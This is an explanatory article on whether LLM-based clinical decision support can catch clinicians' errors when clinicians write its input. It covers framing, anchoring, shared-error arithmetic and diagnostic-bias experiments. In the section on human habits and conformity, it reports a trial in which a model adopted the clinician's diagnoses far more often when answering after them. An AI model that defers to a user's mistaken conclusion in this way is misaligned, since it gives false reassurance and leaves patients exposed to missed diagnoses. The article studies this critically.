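# AI decision support as a check on human error when people supply its input

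## What does an AI assistant see when it checks a clinician?

Decision support is software that takes information about a case and returns advice to the person who has to decide. In medicine, it includes alerts, reminders, standard sets of orders and diagnostic aids, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. Some newer tools run on a large language model (LLM, or "the model"), an AI system trained on text that answers in text. A clinician gives the model a few lines about a patient and gets back, for example, a treatment plan or a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could still explain the case. The model can also act as a checker by commenting on what the clinician already intends to do.

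Diagnostic errors are common enough to make a tool that catches them attractive. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites estimates that each year in the United States, about 12 million adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care and diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on an OpenAI model to catch such errors. OpenAI describes it as a "real-time safety net", TIME likened it to a senior physician reviewing a trainee's care plan, and WNYC titled its coverage *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool. But a later randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled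 clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, dispute the assumption that a second automated check can only reduce error, which they say often underlies health systems' deployment of LLMs. They argue that a second reasoner helps only insofar as it fails differently from the first, so the protection depends on the model's errors being independent of the clinician's. Roughly, this means that the model is no more likely to be wrong about a patient when the clinician is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* questions a related assumption, that a model's accuracy passes to the clinician who uses it.

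An LLM that works from notes has only the clinician's account of the patient, so if that account contains the clinician's mistake, the LLM will base its check on it. One general practitioner interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a 2025 study of AI in melanoma detection, said that having the AI was like having another person in the room. Unlike an LLM that works from notes, a person in the room can look at the patient and ask her questions.

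### One patient, from suspicion to advice

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman is known to have heart failure. Her heart pumps too weakly, and during flare-ups ("exacerbations") fluid backs up into her lungs and legs. She arrives at an emergency department short of breath, but this time the cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung.

Pulmonary embolism and heart failure are easy to confuse. Chor (2025), in *Pulmonary Embolism in a Patient With Undifferentiated Dyspnoea*, notes that they can present in similar ways and share risk factors, that people with heart failure have nearly double the usual risk of an embolism, and that an embolism can bring on acute heart failure. Chor's patient was a 76-year-old man with heart disease, crackles at the base of both lungs and swelling in both legs. His doctors provisionally diagnosed heart failure. Then a blood test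 for clotting came back at about seventy times the upper limit of normal, and a CT scan showed clots in both lungs. Roh, Baek and Park (2026), in *Pulmonary thromboembolism with prolonged pulmonary infarction during intensive decongestion*, similarly warn that breathlessness, low oxygen and fluid around the lungs can all be mistaken for heart failure that is not responding to treatment.

In the invented patient's case, the events that lead to the AI's advice begin before the doctor meets her. A triage nurse enters the reason for the visit as "short of breath, heart failure", although "short of breath" would have been enough. The doctor reads this and forms a suspicion.

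In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1% of the visits, the reason for the visit recorded by the triage nurse mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, physicians tested for a pulmonary embolism in 8.8% of those visits and 13.4% of the rest, and the tests they did order came 15.5 minutes later. They also ordered the standard blood test for heart failure more often. Yet the share of patients found within 30 days to have had an embolism was about the same, 1.2% against 1.1%. The nurse's mention of heart failure changed who was tested even though, as far as the data can show, it didn't help predict who had an embolism.

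Ly and colleagues read this as a sign of anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a first answer or impression. They caution that nobody assigned the labels at random, and that patients labelled with heart failure tended to have a more severe form of it. Those patients may also have described their symptoms as the old trouble coming back, so that the physician took the idea from them rather than from the screen. Ly and colleagues also expect anchoring to account for only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall. For an AI checker later in the process, though, it hardly matters whether the idea came from the nurse or the patient, because the doctor has it before the examination begins in either case.

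The suspicion then affects what the doctor does. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) separates anchoring from confirmation bias, in which clinicians ask the questions and order the tests that would support their current hypothesis, and read ambiguous signs in its favour. So the doctor asks the patient whether she sleeps propped up on pillows and whether she has been taking her tablets. He listens to her lungs, hears crackles, and presses her ankles. He decides what each finding means. Then he writes a note like this: known heart failure, three days of worsening breathlessness, crackles at both bases, ankle swelling, heart failure exacerbation. He asks the AI which dose of diuretic (a drug that clears fluid) she should have.

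By the time an AI assistant checks a clinician's work, people have already done a good deal of framing. Framing is the choice of facts, words, labels and question through which a person presents a case, and it can be unintentional. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, list what an early version of AI Consult passed to the model: age and sex, vital signs, the free-text history and examination, chronic illnesses, laboratory results, and the clinician's own diagnosis and medication orders. Most of this is pre-interpreted input, material that a person has already selected, judged or labelled. A potassium level is closer to raw evidence, but somebody still had to decide to order the test.

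When the doctor decides whether to accept the model's answer, the best-known danger is automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. Our doctor could make both errors at once, by giving the diuretic and by not ordering a scan that nothing on the screen suggested. If the model's agreement is based on the doctor's own label, it also makes him more confident without giving him new evidence. Ten of the staff whom Obong’o and colleagues interviewed used the tool only occasionally, often to confirm a decision. When a model agrees entirely with a clinician, Barish, Auerbach and Ranji (2026), in *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a practical guide for hospital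 doctors, advise asking it to argue against the favoured diagnosis.

### Four ways in for the mistake

The simplest way for the error to enter is by omission. The doctor never asks whether it hurts to breathe in or whether she has spent the past fortnight in bed, and he does not compare her calves, where a clot of this kind often starts. The note mentions none of this, so a reader can't tell whether the findings were absent or the doctor never looked for them. One of the prompts in AI Consult asked the model for gaps in the history and examination, and a model can point out that a note on a breathless patient has nothing about the legs. But it cannot supply the finding, so the advice helps only if the doctor is willing to go back to the bedside and check. Penda's developers added a prompt that graded the documentation itself, because everything else the tool did depended on it. Clinicians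 used that prompt 248 times out of 75,519, though it was available only from September, near the end of the eight-month study.

A misjudged finding is harder to catch. Suppose the doctor does look at her legs, and the left calf is visibly larger, but with heart failure in mind he puts it down to fluid and writes "swelling of both ankles". The note now contains a false statement that reads like a plain observation and fits the diagnosis, so nothing appears to be missing. The model might still catch the error if something else in the record conflicts with the diagnosis, such as an oxygen level too low for the otherwise mild findings. If nothing does, even a sound reading of the note leads to the wrong conclusion.

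A clinician may also record a conclusion as if it were a fact. "Heart failure exacerbation" is the doctor's inference, but it appears in the diagnosis field as data, like the blood pressure. This does more harm when the label replaces the observations ("her usual heart failure picture"), because a reader then has nothing to test it against. Martínez and Martínez point out that electronic records prominently display such labels, including triage categories, referral reasons and earlier clinicians' assessments, and they treat the effect on the next reader as an open question.

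Barish and colleagues show how a clinician can word the same kind of case differently. Their example is a 70-year-old woman with heart failure and metastatic stomach cancer, whose doctors first blamed her breathing trouble on pneumonia and a heart failure exacerbation. Their suggested summary for the model presents neither diagnosis as established. It reports that she has had antibiotics and diuretics for three days and that her oxygen is still getting worse. In their scenario, the model then proposes lung damage from her chemotherapy drug, which nobody had considered, and she recovers on steroids. This teaching case provides no data, but it illustrates well how wording matters. However, the guide also tells the clinician to highlight features that support or count against the working diagnosis, so that diagnosis still influences what the model is given.

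Finally, a clinician's question can presuppose the diagnosis. If a patient has a pulmonary embolism and the clinician asks "What dose of diuretic for her heart failure exacerbation?", the model can answer correctly while the clot goes unnoticed. Asking "What could explain this breathlessness?" would allow the model to suggest an embolism. Real tools encourage the narrower kind of question. An early version of AI Consult had a "management plan" button that returned treatment guidance for whatever diagnosis the clinician had listed, without addressing other aspects of care, and it accounted for 23% of all uses. The FDA's ordinary examples of decision support include a program that lists treatment options for heart failure patients by stage of disease. Such software serves its purpose, but nobody should count it as a check on the diagnosis. The version of AI Consult that Agweyu and colleagues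 tested generated recommendations automatically as the clinician documented the visit, so clinicians largely no longer chose the question, though they still wrote the notes.

### When the description is right and the reasoning is wrong

In a second version of the case, the same doctor, at the end of a long shift, examines the patient properly and records the findings: left calf swollen and tender, sharp pain on breathing in, lungs clear, a hip operation three weeks ago. He then concludes that this is heart failure, because it has been heart failure the last four times. The diagnosis is as wrong as before, but his notes contain everything needed to correct it, and a reader who does not share his expectation has an excellent chance of catching the error.

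According to Barish and colleagues, LLMs have solved complex simulated cases at rates equal to or better than those of expert clinicians. Much of this evidence comes from vignettes, written cases used in experiments, which typically give the patient's complaint, history, examination findings and any test results. The writer of each vignette has decided which facts matter and, unless the experiment calls for a distortion, recorded them accurately. A model's score on ordinary vignettes therefore shows how well it reasons when the history-taking, examination and recording have been done properly. It does not show how often the model would catch the problem when a clinician has left out part of the examination, such as comparing the patient's calves.

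Scoring a diagnosis also requires a reference standard, which is the answer it is compared with and the evidence for that answer. For a vignette, the people who built the test supply it. For the breathless patient, it would be a CT scan of the lungs, which exists only if someone suspects a clot and orders one. Ly and colleagues addressed this by counting embolisms found up to 30 days later, assuming that a missed clot would keep causing symptoms until someone found it.

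### Software that reads the scan itself

Some systems work from medical images instead of a clinician's description. Lowe's *'Second set of eyes' can save patients' lives*, a local newspaper report from October 2026, describes doctors using AI to analyze CT scans and X-rays. If our patient had a scan, this kind of software could find the clot whatever the note contained, because the doctor's belief in heart failure would not change the image.

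But she has to get the scan first, and the Veterans Affairs figures suggest that the label in the triage field makes this less likely. Giving the AI raw input removes the doctor's interpretation of the evidence, but he still decides which evidence to collect. Raw input also doesn't guarantee that the AI's errors will differ from the doctor's. Amoei and colleagues cite work on breast screening in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

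An audio recording of the consultation would fall somewhere in between. It would preserve the patient's remark that it hurts to breathe in, even if the doctor didn't think it worth writing down. But it would not include the answer to a question he never asked, or how the calf felt under his hand. WNYC describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a sign of a possible heart defect in an infant, and who credits AI Consult with helping her not to miss it. She may well be right, but a tool that works from typed notes receives only her description of the sound.

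US regulation draws a line in nearly the same place. Under the FDA guidance, software that analyses a medical image or the electrical trace of a heartbeat is a medical device. Software that works from a radiologist's written report, or from a heart trace that a clinician has already annotated as abnormal, can fall outside device regulation if it meets the other conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. So the software that relies most on a human account can also receive the least oversight. The FDA's recommendations for meeting the review condition include explaining how users should obtain the inputs and alerting them in the output to missing, corrupted or unexpected values. Such an alert would help if the leg examination were left blank, but not if it were wrongly recorded as "swelling of both ankles" in a woman with heart failure,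 because that is an expected value.

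## How much protection does a second checker give if errors are shared?

Suppose a clinician and an AI checker each get one case in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the clinician is right or wrong, then both will be wrong on one case in a hundred. The AI will have the right answer for nine-tenths of the clinician's mistakes. If their errors are not independent, the AI could have the right answer for anywhere from none to all of the clinician's mistakes, even with the same error rates.

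A shared error is a case that both the person and the AI get wrong. The catch rate is the share of the person's errors on which the AI gives the right answer. If the AI's errors were independent of the person's, the catch rate would equal the AI's ordinary accuracy, 90% in this example, and a hospital could judge the check by the AI's test score alone.

### The catch rate when some errors are in the input

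The two versions of the breathless woman's case call for different catch rates. In the first, the doctor's mistake was already in the case input, meaning everything the AI receives about a case. In the second, he recorded his findings properly and then drew the wrong conclusion. Let h be the clinician's error rate and s the share of those errors that are already in the input. Let c1 be the catch rate for errors in the input and c0 the catch rate for errors that arise later. Then:

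catch rate = (1 − s) × c0 + s × c1

shared errors, as a share of all cases = h × (1 − catch rate)

Here is an example with invented numbers. The clinician gets 10% of cases wrong, and 60% of those errors are already in the input (s = 0.6). The model catches 90% of the later errors (c0 = 0.9) but only 20% of the errors in its input (c1 = 0.2). Among 1,000 patients, the clinician's 100 errors divide like this:

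| Where the error arose | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the input | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Later | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 52 |

The model catches 48% of the clinician's errors, and both are wrong on 5.2% of cases. If a checker with a 10% error rate erred independently of the clinician, both would be wrong on 1% of cases.

Better reasoning would not help much here. Catching every later error would raise the overall catch rate from 48% to 52%, because only 4 of the 52 missed errors are later ones. Doubling c1 to 0.4 would raise it to 60%. If the model caught none of the errors in its input, the catch rate could not exceed 40%, however well it reasoned.

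A catch helps the patient only if the clinician accepts the correction. If clinicians in the example accepted half of the model's correct objections, they would fix 24 of their 100 errors. A September 2026 review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to an LLM had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. The scores don't show whether physicians turned down good advice or never obtained it. The catch rate also leaves out cases in which bad advice changes a clinician's correct decision.

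### Two patients, one note

One reason to expect a low c1 is that no reader, human or machine, can tell two patients apart from identical notes. If the doctor saw a second woman with the same history who really did have a heart failure exacerbation, and he wrote the same note for her, a model that had only the note would have no basis for answering differently. The answer "heart failure" would be wrong for the first woman, and "pulmonary embolism" would be wrong for the second.

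Suppose that of every 100 patients with this note, 90 have heart failure and 10 have a clot. A model that must give a single answer does best by answering "heart failure" every time, which is wrong for 10 of them. Better training can bring a weak model up to 90% accuracy, but nothing can take it further, because the note doesn't contain what separates the two groups. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) similarly counts any wrong decision by a radiologist as a failure, even if a misleading X-ray made it the best feasible decision.

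In practice the limit is often less strict, because two patients' notes are seldom identical and a single oxygen reading may be enough to tell them apart. The limit also applies only to what a model can conclude from the note, so the model can still prompt the doctor to go back and compare the patient's calves.

### What a blank in the note means

How should a reader interpret a note that doesn't mention the patient's calves? Suppose, again with invented numbers, that of 100 breathless patients, 20 have a clot and 80 have heart failure, so the odds of a clot are 1 to 4. One calf is visibly swollen in 8 of the 20 patients with a clot (40%) and 4 of the 80 with heart failure (5%).

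If the doctor looks and finds the swelling, the patient is one of those 12, of whom 8 have a clot, so the probability of a clot rises from 20% to 67%. If he looks and finds no swelling, she is one of the other 88, of whom 12 have a clot, and the probability falls to about 14%. If he never looks, it stays at 20%.

A blank could mean that the doctor found no swelling or didn't check. Suppose doctors check the calves of half these patients, chosen without regard to who has a clot, and write something down only when they find swelling. Then 94 of the 100 notes don't mention swelling, and 16 of those 94 patients (17%) have a clot. So a blank can be weak evidence against a clot, but how weak depends on the doctors' habits, which the note doesn't record.

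Treating one blank as a normal finding does little damage, since it lowers the estimate from 20% to 14%. But if a note is blank on three signs as informative as this one, and a reader takes all three to be absent, the estimate drops to about 6% (assuming the signs occur independently of one another within each disease). A doctor who would order a scan at 20% might not at 6%. A false entry such as "swelling of both ankles" does more harm than a blank, because a reader will take one-sided swelling to be absent and lower the estimate to 14%, when the true finding would have raised it to 67%.

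### Hard cases

Faulty input is one of four sources of shared error. A clinician and a model can also both be wrong because the case is hard for both, because the model learned human habits from its training text, or because one of them conforms to the other.

Software engineers encountered the problem of hard cases decades ago. In multi-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs for the same task, and the system uses the majority output. Estimates of its reliability assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once a program had passed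 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

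About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Such points form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer allowed for only one of these. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because they had refined it after an earlier experiment. A flawed specification, the counterpart of a flawed note, would presumably have caused more shared faults.

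Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs and doesn't show that the method is useless. Some of the method's proponents attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs written separately should be expected to fail together. They define the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If we pick two programs and one input at random, then:

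chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the prediction from independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin affects the other, but because they share the condition, both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

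Medical cases could vary much more in difficulty. Suppose 90% of cases are straightforward, and a clinician and a model each get 5% of them wrong. The other 10% are hard, and each gets 55% of them wrong. Both still have an overall error rate of 10%, but they are now wrong together on 3.25% of cases instead of 1%, and the model catches 67.5% of the clinician's errors instead of 90%. This happens even when the notes are sound, so it lowers c0. Replacing 0.9 with 0.675 in the earlier example lowers the overall catch rate from 48% to 39%.

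Taking a vote among several models may not solve the problem of shared errors. Eckhardt and Lee show that adding programs to a majority vote makes a wrong result more likely on inputs where more than half of the programs would fail.

A model, though, may find different cases hard than clinicians do. Strigini and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious features on mammograms for a radiologist. When the two look separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive if radiologists and the software tend to miss the same cancers. If the software is strong where radiologists are weak, it is negative, and the pair does better than it would if their errors were independent. Strigini and colleagues note that such software could be very useful even if it were much worse at finding most other cancers.

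Evidence from breast screening suggests a modest overlap between the errors of radiologists and those of AI. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists independently read each mammogram. Some of these were cancers that both radiologists had missed and that a later panel judged to have been visible at the time. The models found most of those (83% and 80%), though a smaller share than of the cancers that screening had detected (90% and 87%). The models worked from the images themselves, not from a radiologist's description of them.

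In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems all ranked a wrong diagnosis first in 8 of 150 cases, and in 7 of those 8, every participating physician did too. Some of these cases may be faulty rather than hard, because they give too little information or have a questionable reference answer.

### Human habits and conformity

An LLM learns largely from text that people wrote, and that text contains their mistakes. In *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025) explain that the training data may overrepresent some kinds of patient, and that the labels used in training may reinforce what clinicians already assume. They cite an experiment in which four commercial models all recommended outdated formulas that adjust kidney function and lung capacity for a patient's race. A clinician who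 had learned the same formulas would see nothing wrong with that advice, and a more complete patient note wouldn't correct it.

Mahajan and colleagues' article is a commentary, so it makes this route plausible but doesn't show how much shared error comes from it. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, a November 2025 experimental study, found that LLMs kept to familiar patterns on medical questions written to depart from them, much as people do in the *Einstellung* effect. But Amoei and colleagues point out that a clinician and a model can both be prone to anchoring without anchoring on the same cases, so they want each hospital to measure the overlap on its own cases.

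A model may adopt a clinician's mistake even when the note contains everything needed to correct it. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. A model that adopts the clinician's conclusions will catch fewer errors of every kind, so both c0 and c1 fall. The check also fails when the clinician gives way to the model. Errors that looked independent when the two worked separately may therefore not be independent when they work together.

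### What happens when physicians and models read the same case

The best evidence that human and AI errors differ comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 2,133 vignettes for which physicians had already submitted 40,762 differential diagnoses on an online platform. Combining one physician's list with one model's gave better results than either alone. When both members of a pair were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely than two models to have put the same wrong diagnosis first.

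That second finding relies on a low standard of comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. A physician can easily share fewer errors with a model than two such models share with each other, and still be far from independent of it.

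Zöller and colleagues' figures show that the errors were not independent. Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases. Depending on the model, the LLMs listed it in 31% to 51% of those cases, compared with 46% to 66% of all cases. An individual physician and the best model therefore both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% or so expected if their errors were independent. Five physicians' pooled lists missed the diagnosis in only 22% of cases, but the models listed it in just 17% to 32% of those cases. This pattern would be expected if some cases are hard for both people and models.

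These were 2024-era models, and current ones would probably catch more errors. The catch rate also understates the value of disagreement, which can help even when the model is wrong. If the doctor writes "heart failure", the model suggests pneumonia and the patient has a clot, the doctor still has a reason to investigate further. Physicians and models give the same wrong diagnosis less often than pairs of models do, which is an advantage because a shared error gives the doctor no such reason.

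But the study can't show what happens when the clinician's mistake is in the input. The platform's editors had confirmed that each vignette contained enough information to support the correct diagnosis. The physicians who missed the diagnosis hadn't examined the patient or written the case, and the models didn't see their answers. So s was zero and neither side could conform to the other, which means the results are evidence about c0 but not c1. Zöller and colleagues think the gains they found are probably an upper bound on those in clinical practice, because of how the platform selected its cases. To estimate c1, researchers would have to give the models physicians' own notes on what they noticed when examining patients.

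## How does a suspected diagnosis change the findings people report?

In Zöller and colleagues' comparison, physicians and models worked from the same written findings, which editors had already checked. In a clinic, the doctor who suspects heart failure also decides whether he can hear crackles in the lungs. His suspicion can affect what he reports, so an AI that reads his findings may not be able to assess the case independently of a wrong diagnosis. This overlap is often hard to see in medical writing, because a case report lists the findings and then the diagnosis, as if the doctor had finished collecting the findings before he thought of the diagnosis.

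Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, point out that computer decision aids normally dealt with how to combine the evidence and did not allow for a provisional diagnosis influencing what counted as evidence. LeBlanc (1996), in *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis*, describes two such programs, Iliad and Meditel. A doctor typed in the features he had observed, and the program returned a list of plausible diagnoses and the tests that would best tell them apart. LeBlanc objects that this approach treats the whole problem as one of weighing evidence and ignores the difficulty of observing it. A doctor who types a note into an LLM is relying on much the same approach.

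### One X-ray, two histories

Norman and colleagues tested the assumption on chest X-rays of very young children, some of whom had bronchiolitis, a viral infection that inflames the smallest airways. Radiologists look for five features, including over-inflated lungs and thickened airway walls. None of these is unique to bronchiolitis, and a child with the disease may lack any of them.

In the first experiment, three leading paediatric radiologists marked each of five features as present, absent or equivocal on 50 films, half of them from children with bronchiolitis, and did so again a week later. They had no clinical history, and nobody asked them for a diagnosis. On 16 occasions, a radiologist reversed all five marks on a film between the two readings. In 14 of these, all five changes went in the same direction, which should have happened only about once if the radiologists had judged each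 feature on its own. They seem to have decided whether the film as a whole showed a sick or a healthy child, and marked the doubtful features to match.

Norman and colleagues then varied the suspected diagnosis themselves. They chose 26 films that were hard to interpret and paired each with two histories. One described fever, cough and rapid breathing, the standard picture of bronchiolitis, and the other described a well child having a routine check before surgery. Four expert radiologists each read half of these films with one history and half with the other, so two experts read every film with each history. To keep the task believable, the researchers added 24 clear-cut films with matching histories.

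The suggestive history raised the experts' ratings of bronchiolitis by half a point to a point on a six-point scale. This is arguably correct, since a fever and a cough are evidence. But the experts also reported about half a feature more per film, an increase of 25% to 50%, on the same films. Four first-year radiology residents showed a similar shift in a third experiment, so experience did not obviously protect against the effect.

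The experiments had only eight readers, one disease and a form that listed only the features of bronchiolitis, so they can't establish how large the effect is in ordinary practice. When Norman and colleagues left out the "equivocal" marks, the shift was still statistically significant for experts and residents combined, but not for experts alone. It is also unclear whether the history misled the experts or helped them. On the difficult films of healthy children, they marked each feature 28% of the time on average with the suggestive history and 14% with the well-child history. On films of children with bronchiolitis, the figures were 32% and 34%. These figures suggest that the well-child history improved the experts' readings by leading them to dismiss features that weren't there, but the pattern was significant in only some analyses. A label that makes people dismiss findings is still a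 worry for the breathless woman, because it could lead her doctor to dismiss her swollen calf.

### Heart traces and photographs

Reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, takes less visual judgement than reading a cloudy X-ray, but a patient's history still affects how people read it. Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999), in *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation*, gave the same ten ECGs to 30 medical students, 15 residents and 15 cardiologists. Each ECG came with no history, a short history suggesting the correct diagnosis, or one suggesting the most plausible wrong diagnosis. A correct history improved accuracy by 4% to 12%, depending on the readers' training. A misleading one reduced it by 5% among cardiologists, 25% among residents and 19% among students. Unlike in the X-ray experiments, expertise seems to have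 helped, at least with the final diagnosis. The history also changed which features of the trace people listed.

Attempts to weaken the effect have had little success. LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues suggested a diagnosis to students who had learned ten ECG diagnoses, and asked them to report every feature they could see. They told some students that only three named diagnoses were possible, which should have kept the alternatives in mind, but the suggestion influenced these students' findings as strongly as it did the others'. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues tested two kinds of checklist, one aimed at cognitive bias and the other at knowledge of ECGs. Neither significantly improved performance overall, although checklists may help novices.

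Ambiguity doesn't fully explain these results. In a laboratory simulation of medical diagnosis, Hannah and Brooks (2006) asked people to judge how likely an item was to belong to a suggested category before they classified it. Making that judgment biased them towards the suggestion, even though the items were unambiguous, the rules were explicit and nobody was in a hurry.

LeBlanc (2000), in *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features*, used ECGs and photographs of patients. Proposing a second, competing diagnosis had a large effect on people's conclusions but only a small one on the features they reported. LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman (2002) covered the same subject in *Believing is seeing*. If this holds in the clinic, a doctor might reconsider heart failure after an AI suggests a pulmonary embolism, but still leave "swelling of both ankles" in the note.

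Clinicians also overlook things in plain view. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, medical students and experts looked at photographs that each clearly showed a key feature of the patient's problem. Their diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20% when the researchers described those features in words. So although a clinician's description may lose some of the raw evidence, a good one can point a second reader to something they would have missed in the image.

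### Why some dependence is sensible

Norman and colleagues don't conclude that radiologists should ignore the history. Many apparent abnormalities have innocent explanations. A heart can look enlarged on an X-ray because the patient was at an angle to the film. The blood level of creatinine, which can reveal kidney disease, also varies with body mass, protein in the diet and pregnancy. Working out which abnormalities are real is part of a diagnostician's skill, and the rest of the case helps. Radiologists who find a tumour sometimes return to an earlier film they had passed as normal and now see the disease beginning. A scientist who rechecks a measurement because it conflicts with a well-supported theory does something similar, and runs the same risk of explaining away an awkward result.

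Outside experiments, most histories are true. Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues, in *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents’ Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 52 cardiology residents twelve cases of chest pain, with either the history or the ECG first. Residents who already knew the history read the ECG faster, in 40 seconds on average rather than 64, and their final accuracy was almost the same, at 0.75 compared with 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The histories came from real patients and contained no planted misdiagnosis, so the experiment can't show what effect a false lead would have had.

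Findings influenced by a suspected diagnosis can cause errors when someone else treats them as independent evidence. Suppose bronchiolitis and good health are equally likely at first, and a history of fever and cough makes bronchiolitis three times as likely as health, which gives it a probability of 75%. The X-ray is too unclear to add any evidence, but the radiologist, knowing the history, marks the airway walls as thickened. A second reader gets both the history and the mark, and treats the mark as separate evidence that also triples the odds. The odds become 9 to 1, and the probability 90%. The second reader has counted the history twice, even though the radiologist's call may have been defensible.

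An LLM that reads "known heart failure, crackles at both bases, ankle swelling" could make the same error. The three items appear to agree, but knowing the diagnosis may have made the examiner more likely to report the other two, and the note doesn't show by how much.

### How a favoured diagnosis changes the weight of new facts

A doctor can record a finding correctly and still misjudge its importance. Predecisional information distortion occurs when people who are leaning towards one option, but haven't yet decided, interpret new information in its favour. Researchers usually measure this with the "stepwise evolution of preference" method, in which people receive facts one at a time and rate each as it arrives.

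Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians’ diagnostic judgments*, used the method with UK family doctors. The doctors read about three patients, one of whom was breathless from either heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each case opened with three facts that pointed strongly to one of two diagnoses, and chance decided which. Four neutral facts followed, each giving equal support to both. The doctors rated from 0 to 10 how much each fact supported each diagnosis, and then estimated which diagnosis was now more likely. A control group rated the same facts in scrambled order, each attached to a different patient, so that no diagnosis could take the lead. The comparison gives two measures:

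distortion towards the leading diagnosis = doctor's rating for it − control group's average rating for it

distortion against the trailing diagnosis = control group's average rating for it − doctor's rating for it

One of the facts was that a tired patient didn't feel like doing much in the evenings except watch television. Suppose the control group rated this fact 5 for depression and 5 for diabetes. A doctor who already favoured depression and rated it 5 for depression and 4 for diabetes would have lowered the diabetes rating by a point and left the depression rating unchanged.

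The 96 doctors in the experimental group rated facts an average of 0.89 points too low for the trailing diagnosis. They also rated facts 0.20 points too high for the leading one, but that difference could have been due to chance. In a second study, 85 other doctors served as their own controls a month apart, and the corresponding figures were 0.82 and 0.09. The more likely a doctor thought the leading diagnosis was, the more they distorted the next fact, so an early preference could reinforce itself.

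The doctors' initial preference didn't always last, however. One case ended with three facts that supported the other diagnosis as strongly as the first three had supported the original, so the evidence overall favoured neither. Across both studies, 34% of the doctors still preferred their original diagnosis, 54% had switched to the other, and only 12% correctly judged the two equally likely. Most seem to have given too much weight to whatever they read last, which is the opposite of anchoring.

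The way the questions were asked may also partly explain the result about trailing diagnoses. Earlier studies had used a single scale, from "favours diagnosis A" to "favours diagnosis B", which measures the balance between the two diagnoses but not how well a fact fits each one. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, had 50 family doctors think aloud over the telephone. Half used the single scale, and half used a separate scale for each diagnosis. Doctors with separate scales remarked that a fact did not support the trailing diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 7% for doctors with the single scale. They also made such remarks more often about the diagnosis they favoured (14% against 3%). Rating each diagnosis separately apparently made them more critical of both.

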